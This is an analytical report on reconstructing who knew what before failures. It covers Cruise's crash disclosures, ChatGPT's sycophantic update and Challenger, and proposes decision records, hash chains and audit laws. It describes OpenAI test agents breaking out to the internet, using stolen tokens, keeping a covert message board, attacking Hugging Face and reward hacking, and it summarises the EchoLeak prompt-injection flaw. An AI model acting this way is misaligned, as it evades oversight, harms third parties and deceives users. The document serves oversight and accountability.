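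Even a careful report can contain conflicting times. Quinn Emanuel's report puts the briefing of the mayor's office at 9:05 in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, because Wood showed the video at that briefing and also seems to have taken part in a preparatory meeting that began at 9:05.

### What the regulators had been told

Who knew about the dragging is a separate question from who knew that the regulators had missed it. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each briefing and wait for questions. Notes from the preparatory meeting show that Fenrick considered the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the video kept freezing during the NHTSA briefing, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Afterwards Andrew Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. At least one lawyer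 therefore knew that NHTSA had not seen the dragging.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 the paralegal filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of a crash. The rules called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report left out the dragging. The paralegal had sent a draft to Fenrick and Rubenstein, and by then Fenrick knew about the dragging. A reader who saw only the paralegal's row would take the omission for an innocent mistake. Some staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the report had to cover only the collision itself, which may be why nobody added the dragging. The table can show that Fenrick had the information, but not why she left the draft unchanged.

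One sentence in Cruise's statements to the press began as a mistake and became something worse. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team wrote that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian, and nobody on the team knew otherwise at the time. After the leaders' meeting at 6:45 a.m., senior members of the team knew the sentence was false, but staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. According to one interviewee, the leaders had decided not to correct a statement already on social media because they thought editing it would hurt the company's credibility.

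Accounts of the DMV briefing on 3 October conflict. The DMV said that the video it saw ended before the second movement. Almost all of Cruise's participants remembered Wood playing the full version, though several said that it froze. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so it heard directly only from Cruise's side. Cruise's staff recalled that when they showed the DMV a different recording on 13 October, an official asked where the nine-camera view was. The full video had nine camera views, so some of it had probably played at the briefing, even if the officials never saw the end.

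One employee wrote in a text message that he had heard a participant in the DMV briefing say they were lucky the regulators had missed the dragging. He later said that he had not heard the remark directly and could not remember who had told him about it. Another interviewee gave a similar secondhand account. If it was made, the remark would show that the speaker knew the DMV had missed the dragging, but the evidence for it is weak.

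According to Fortune (2024), Quinn Emanuel's investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not settle what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen. A Cruise employee had interviewed some of them about a week after the crash, and according to his notes, one had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel did not learn about two of these staff members until after layoffs in December. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. Investigators should therefore try to identify and interview junior staff before they leave.

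### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its main reasons were that staff had tried to play the full video, sent it to NHTSA within hours, and successfully shown it to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon.

The authorities took a harsher view. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) says that NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports. In November, according to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, so there was no trial.

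The Justice Department described much the same events as the law firm had: a spoken summary that omitted the dragging, a video that failed, and a written report that Cruise did not correct. But the department accused the company of providing a false record with "intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, in a charge quoted in *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report* (Hope, 2024).

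The admission is a good reason not to treat the finding on intent by lawyers Cruise hired as final. But companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Cruise made the admission as a company, so it would go in a row for the company in the table, and it doesn't change what the evidence shows about Fenrick, Wood or the paralegal.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

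There is much less public evidence about OpenAI. Its technical report doesn't name the staff who saw the early warnings or quote their messages, so most rows would have to describe groups rather than individuals. The events OpenAI disclosed are easier to arrange by date. Every entry below comes from that report.

| Date in 2026 | What the records contained | Who saw it | Did it reach someone able to act? |
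|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, the software-package server | No one mentioned | No evidence |
| 13 May | An agent used a leaked Hugging Face access token | No one mentioned | No evidence |
| About 26 May | Agents got online, and some used the message board | "An internal team" saw one agent using the board and some of the forbidden access | Unclear |
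| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network and used the board | On-call responders | Yes, but the run continued |
| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Incident responders | Yes for the break-in; leaders did not grasp the role of the board |

The notes agents left each other were one sign in May. Another came on 26 May, when agents found six leaked access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent also set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI says that this happened in an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence of a connection with the attack Hugging Face disclosed in July. Still, OpenAI's agents were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into the site's production systems. The report does not mention anyone noticing this at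 the time.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out another sign in the training records, where models sometimes received positive rewards after using unintended methods. One agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and got the reward.

The on-call responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. That could mean that nobody told them, or that somebody did and they failed to take it in. The leaders did know about the administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaw, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

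WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". This agrees with the technical report if "we" means the security leaders, but it is wrong if "we" means OpenAI, because a team had seen the board in May and responders had in June. These statements would seem to contradict each other in a table with a single row for OpenAI.

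WIRED asked why the employees who knew about the board apparently hadn't told Stuckey and the other executives. A spokesperson didn't answer the question, and repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. WIRED also asked why an alert came a day after the 4 July outage. The delay may have been much shorter than a day, because the report puts the outage "late on July 4" and the alert on 5 July, without giving an exact time for either.

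The 27 June decision matters more. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was unnecessary, but it doesn't say whom they advised or whether they knew what the other team had seen in May. If they knew, they had reason to think the problem was persistent and not the new oddity it would otherwise have seemed.

OpenAI also claims, in a passage WIRED quotes, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June people investigated an alert and let the run continue.

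Outsiders learned about the agents' conduct before they learned what staff had seen. Willison's notes on OpenAI's 5 August talk describe the message board and the internet access in May, but do not mention any employees noticing them. The technical report added that information three weeks later.

Replacing the compromised server erased the agents' messages on it, but the technical report says that OpenAI had preserved the server's storage on 5 July, so the messages may still exist. If they do, they could show what the responders would have been able to read on 27 June.

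### Why a warning looks stronger afterwards

The alert of 27 June may not have been an obvious prediction of the attack, though it can look like one in hindsight. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 2% of test runs end in an escape, and a certain warning sign appears in 80% of runs that end in an escape and 20% of runs that don't. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers would be as follows.

| | Escape | No escape | Total |
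|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning sign | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An engineer who sees the sign knows only that the run is one of the 212 that show it. Sixteen of those end in an escape, so the risk is about 7.5%. A reviewer who starts from the 20 runs that ended in an escape finds the sign in 16 of them, so it seems to have been a reliable warning. The reviewer is unlikely to come across the 196 runs in which the sign appeared but no escape followed.

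This difference comes from looking only at the runs that went wrong, so it would exist even if the reviewer had no hindsight bias. Counting the false alarms too corrects it.

A risk of 7.5%, nearly four times the usual 2%, may still call for action. Stopping every run that showed the sign would prevent 16 of the 20 escapes but also stop 196 runs unnecessarily. That is about 13 stopped runs for each escape prevented, so the policy is worthwhile if an escape does more than about 13 times as much damage as stopping a run. Stopping a run may waste some computing time and delay a project, while an escape might end in an attack on another company. The responders could therefore have been right that an attack was unlikely and still wrong to let the run continue. They could also have taken a less disruptive step, such as watching the run more closely.

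Several weak signs can also add up. With the same invented numbers, a second independent and equally informative sign would raise the risk from 7.5% to about 25%, and a third to about 57%. The signs at OpenAI involved the same server and similar behaviour, so they were related and together would have raised the risk by less. But different groups saw them in May, June and July, and nobody could combine them without hearing about them all.

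### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Sometimes a warning does reach the people making the decision. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

In the first, on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It did not mention any warnings from staff. In the second, on 2 May, it said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because its other evaluations and a trial with users looked good. It now called this the wrong decision. It also said that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing.

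In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that the update validated users too readily. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The first post gave no information about what the testers knew. The second showed that they had seen something and that the people deciding on the release had considered it. The newspaper's report makes it harder to believe that the testers had only a vague unease about the model's tone. But it relies on what employees said months after the failure, and OpenAI may have meant only that no formal test result had used the word. The date of the channel's first message and a list of its members would help settle the matter.

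### Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

The best model for such a reconstruction is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold. NASA officials challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

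Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct. She studied the official investigation's interviews and a huge archive of NASA documents, and followed the history of the seals forward from the 1970s instead of working back from the explosion. At each stage she asked what information the engineers and managers had and how they interpreted it.

Vaughan found that they had discovered damage to the seals on earlier flights, analysed it and repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the next instance of damage easier to accept. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something it would once have seen as a fault. Engineers who objected on the evening before the launch had themselves accepted the seals as safe enough for earlier flights.

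Her method also changed how particular warnings looked. The severe seal damage on a cold launch in January 1985 seems like an obvious warning about temperature, but the engineers could not show a clear link with cold because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm-weather flight later that year. NASA managers had also repeatedly waived a launch restriction. Vaughan first took this for rule-breaking, then learned that NASA's own rules provided for such waivers.

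An investigator who followed Vaughan's example at OpenAI would include the test runs that ended without harm and record how staff explained each odd thing the agents did. Models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, so some staff may have been used to them by 27 June. That would help explain why an alert about one caused so little alarm, but it is only a hypothesis until someone reads the messages.

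This approach can make bad decisions seem more excusable than they were. Vaughan explained why launching had seemed acceptable to the people who approved it, but that doesn't mean it was acceptable. The engineers objected that same evening, with much the same information, so a different judgement was possible. Her study also took years and relied on records that a presidential commission had obtained, so few investigators of AI incidents will be able to match it.

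### How long companies took to tell others

A disclosure lag is the time between an organisation learning of an incident and telling the people affected or the public. News reports sometimes count from the incident itself, which adds the time the organisation took to notice it. The table below lists the time to notice and the disclosure lag separately for several incidents from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned | Who heard, and when | Days since the incident | Days since the company learned |
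|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' forbidden internet access | 26 May | About 26 May (one team) | The public, 5 August | 71 | About 71 |
| Agents' takeover of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | JFrog, its maker, 6 July | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 | 0 |
| The same attack | From 11 July | 20 July | The public, 21 July | 10 | 1 |
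| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 | Unknown |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | Unclear | The public, 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | Unknown |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency, which reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The range is wide because the starting date is known only to the month.

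OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of its own involvement, so the nine-day delay was a failure to notice. The 84-day delay over the Medicare portal could be a failure to notice or a failure to disclose. If OpenAI found the access in early September while reviewing old records, it reported the access quickly, but if someone at the company knew in June, the company waited almost three months.

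The lag also depends on whose knowledge it is counted from. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the security leaders apparently learned about the agents' message board much later. A company that counts from the day its leaders heard can report a far shorter lag than one that counts from the day an employee first saw the problem. Companies should state both dates. In Cruise's case, the DMV received the full video ten days after Wood's Slack post. Cruise did not tell the public about the dragging until 24 October, 21 days after the post, although Forbes had reported it on 6 October, citing a local politician.

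A delay can also be justified. Publishing a software flaw before its maker has fixed it helps attackers, so it made sense for OpenAI to tell JFrog first. That reason doesn't explain a long wait before telling an organisation whose systems the agents had entered, because the organisation may need to change its passwords or check for damage.

Outside authorities may be able to fill some gaps in OpenAI's account. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 American states asked the company to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's subpoenaed the company in late August. The most useful records would be the messages of the team that saw the board in May, the responders' notes from 27 June, and whatever the leaders read before the tests resumed on 7 July.

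## Keeping records that a later reader can check

Outsiders can judge whether the responders of 27 June made a reasonable choice only if somebody wrote down what the responders knew and expected. A laboratory can help by writing a short record whenever it makes a safety decision and storing its records so that later changes are visible.

### What to write down when making a safety decision

A decision record should state the question, the evidence people had seen, the options, any dissent, a forecast, and who decided. A page is usually enough. The entries below are invented, but OpenAI's staff could have written something like them on 27 June.

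| Item | Invented entry | Later dispute it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should we stop this ExploitGym run? | Whether anyone considered stopping other runs too |
| Evidence seen | The scanning alert and some board messages, but no reports from May | Whether the responders knew about the earlier internet access |
| Options | Stop, cut off Artifactory, watch more closely, continue | Whether a cheaper precaution occurred to anyone |
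| Dissent | One engineer wanted to cut off Artifactory | Whether somebody objected or only remembers objecting |
| Forecast | 5% chance that an agent in this run gets online by 31 July | How likely an escape seemed before there was one |
| Person responsible | The research lead who accepted the advice | Who decided, and who only advised |

The exact question can matter a great deal. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, the public evidence doesn't show what Altman asked Kwon. Either "Does this model need a review?" or "Could we ever skip a review?" might lead to a conversation that somebody later describes as legal clearance.

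People who disagree should write down their own objections, since a chair who has just overruled someone may soften what they said. If nobody objected, the record should show that the chair asked for objections, because a blank space could also mean that nobody asked.

A useful forecast names an event, a date and a probability. Showing that a 5% forecast was wrong takes the outcomes of many such forecasts, not just one. If staff gave a 5% chance of escape to each of 40 unrelated runs, they should expect about two escapes. If 5% was right, eight or more would happen less than one time in a thousand, so that many would mean the staff had badly underestimated the risk. Each person should write down a number before the discussion, or the group may copy the most senior member.

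As with board minutes, the people writing these records will know that outsiders may read them, so the records will be better evidence of the options and forecasts than of anyone's motives. A laboratory can't keep such a record for every choice, but it could require one for releases, exemptions from review, and decisions to continue after a serious alert. Anyone who later finds a mistake should add a dated correction and leave the original unchanged.

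### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. A toy version can be worked out by hand. Each letter counts as its position in the alphabet, from 1 for *a* to 26 for *z*. The hash is the last three digits of the sum of the entry's letters plus seven times the previous hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses zero.

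| Entry | Letter total | Seven times the previous hash | Hash | Hash if the second entry is "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alert | 56 | 0 | 056 | 056 |
| continue | 101 | 392 | 493 | 462 |
| close | 54 | 3,451 | 505 | 288 |

Suppose someone changes "continue" to "stop" to make it look as if the responders stopped the run. Anyone who recalculates the second hash now gets 462, but the log has 493. If the forger replaces 493 with 462, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 288 and the log has 505. The forger can replace that hash too, which leaves a false log in which every hash is correct.

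The chain therefore needs an outside copy of its latest hash. If an auditor received 505 on the day, a log ending in 288 can't be the original. (The toy rule is much too weak for real use. "Stop" and "post" have the same letter total, so a forger could swap them without changing any hash.)

A trusted timestamp does a similar job. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, a company sends a hash of a document to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service does not receive the document itself. The timestamp proves that the document existed by that time, but it doesn't show whether the contents are true or how much earlier they were written. A company that sends one hash a day can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

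A company could also timestamp two contradictory forecasts and later publish only the one that came true. Keeping all forecasts in one numbered chain makes this harder, because an auditor can ask to see every entry.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking an early entry in a long chain means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. To build one, a program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.

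With four entries A, B, C and D, the program hashes A with B and C with D, then combines the two results into a single root hash. To prove that C is in the log, the company supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines it with D's hash, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root. Four entries require two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore requires about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

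The method already works at a large scale. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging what agents do, points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs covering billions of the certificates that identify websites. It also cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach, whose log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Similar proofs can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

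A laboratory could use such a tree to show a regulator one decision record and prove that it was in the log on a given date, without revealing the others. The laboratory would need to add random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the hash of an entry that was either "approved" or "rejected" could hash both words and see which matched.

### False entries and missing ones

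A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was logged or whether any events were left out. Recent proposals for AI agents mostly leave this limitation in place. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to let outsiders check recorded events without trusting the operator, but lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal". *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, readers still have to trust the organisation.

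In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's commands and record what it did. They gave one harness a hash chain and made the harness write false records, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its own check in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost information without any interference. When the model sent several commands in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model left out commands, though they looked complete.

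Dai and colleagues then altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to find the altered copies. They also kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and used a program to compare the two records. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 66 altered and 84 clean records, for which they had set the rules in advance.

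| Who or what checked | Altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside record | 97% | 0% |

There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The difference is still large enough to make a strong case for keeping a second record. Someone also has to compare the two records systematically, because giving the AI models the outside record barely changed how often they identified the fault in a run. The second record must also be out of the agents' reach, which the Artifactory server was not.

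None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Two AI models made those judgements by reading the code, and no person rechecked that finding, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that before anyone looks at the evidence for a company's claim, the company should settle the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

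Zhao uses the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. In one case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the verdict on that email is undecided until another record identifies the sender. Another email was confirmed in the agent's own chat window but has no approval in the separate system that grants permission. If that system's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim would require matching every email to an approval. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

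The method would work for checking the claim that the DSB reviewed every OpenAI model before release. A checker would need the DSB's rules and approvals, and a list of releases from another source, since the DSB's own files might not include a model that skipped the review.

### What incident investigators need

Even unaltered logs may lack the details that explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which the agent was working, and the agent's errors in handling information or choosing actions. To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used.

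An incident report should give the exact model and system version, the tools and their versions, and logs without private information. In case investigators ask, the developer should keep complete inputs and outputs for every part of the system, including filters and any second model that checked the first, with timestamps and a change history. For serious incidents, investigators may also need to rerun the same version of the model.

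One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described the attack but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have misclassified them as a user's request, or identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which of these happened.

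The framework mainly suits a single agent working for a user. Records of an attack by hundreds of agents also need to include what the agents told one another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists such messages, the connections between agents, and the intermediate states of subagents as possible parts of a full description of an agent. It also finds that there is no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents.

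It is harder to decide how long to keep these records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigating or when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. Thirty days would be too short for an incident like the Medicare one, which OpenAI reported almost three months later. However, OpenAI's rules for its internal runs may differ from those for customers' data.

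### What the law requires

Laws increasingly require record-keeping, but the requirements mostly cover published documents and reports to regulators. The table lists the main rules in Europe and three American states.

| Law | What companies must keep | For how long | Who may see it | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs and technical documentation | At least six months for logs, ten years for documentation | Regulators, on request | Fines for misleading regulators |
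| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Model documentation and incident records | Under the code, ten years for documentation and at least five for incidents | The European Commission | Fines for misleading answers to formal requests |
| California, SB 53 | The full text of anything redacted from required publications | Five years | The act creates no general right to see it | Up to $1 million per violation |
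| New York, RAISE Act | Probably the same as California | Probably five years | The state regulator receives incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Full audit reports and redacted text | Audits while the model is in use plus five years, redacted text five years | Auditors see full versions, the public sees redacted ones | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao notes that this duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao adds that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The rules may not cover an experimental model that a laboratory tests internally.

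The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but signatories promise to make a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that called for "the chain of events" and a root cause analysis, and the final version kept both. Signatories also agree to explain how they decided to go ahead with a model, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a decision record.

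The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The law also requires developers to describe and justify what they redact from the documents it makes them publish. Large developers that make an important change to their safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should make unannounced edits to safety policies riskier.

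The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to produce it. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to fit into any category, which helps explain why Johnston thought existing American laws would miss it.

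New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that set its final form, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to IRMI, the attorney general enforces the law and private citizens can't sue under it. Lawmakers dropped an early plan for outside audits, but the state's regulator may add reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

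The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors get full versions of published documents, though a company may stop them from taking notes or copies. A sensible compromise would let auditors keep a hash of each document they read, so they could later prove which version they had seen.

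Developers in Illinois must report critical incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Illinois act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and it gives a 2028 date only for the safety framework and the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reads as if the reporting duty also begins in 2028. The act doesn't specify whether the 72 hours start with an engineer's knowledge or an executive's.

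California and Illinois both excuse a developer's false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exception to California's SB 53 while cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The threat of losing public trust or being prosecuted under other laws probably matters more than the fine.

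### What good records cost

Privacy is the strongest reason to limit logging, because an agent's log may contain a user's emails, browsing and purchases. Hashes help because a company can delete private text but keep its hash, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. The company can't produce the deleted text later, so it should decide how long to keep each kind of record before an incident makes some of them embarrassing. The remaining hash may still count as personal data in Europe if someone can link it to a person.

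Logs of a cyberattack also create a security risk. They may contain working attack methods and stolen passwords, so a large archive would be valuable to another attacker. A laboratory can limit access and remove live passwords while keeping a sealed original. It can also publish hashes without publishing the logs.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. A lawyer could present a forecast of a 5% chance of escape as proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. The forecast would show that staff had considered the risk. But if the decision was reasonable, the record would also help the company defend it, and could support a good-faith defence in California or Illinois. A company without records would have to rely on what its employees remember years later.

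The more serious danger is that staff stop writing things down, or send what they write in disappearing emails, as Sutskever did. If employees see colleagues' private doubts quoted in court, they may move difficult conversations to the phone or route them through lawyers to try to keep them privileged. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody recorded the conversations that would show it.

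It helps to keep decision records short, routine and limited to important decisions. If every release has a record, writing one doesn't look like an accusation, and a missing one is easy to notice. Managers should also avoid punishing people for a single forecast that turns out wrong, or people will learn to make vague forecasts that call outcomes only "possible". Lawmakers could protect some records from use in damages claims, as they do for the NTSB's accident reports, though this would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

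Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged five million tokens, at about four bytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Copies of the machines the agents used would need far more space. But some of the most useful details take up very little. Saving the time of each action would have added a few bytes per action and spared the investigators from estimating it.
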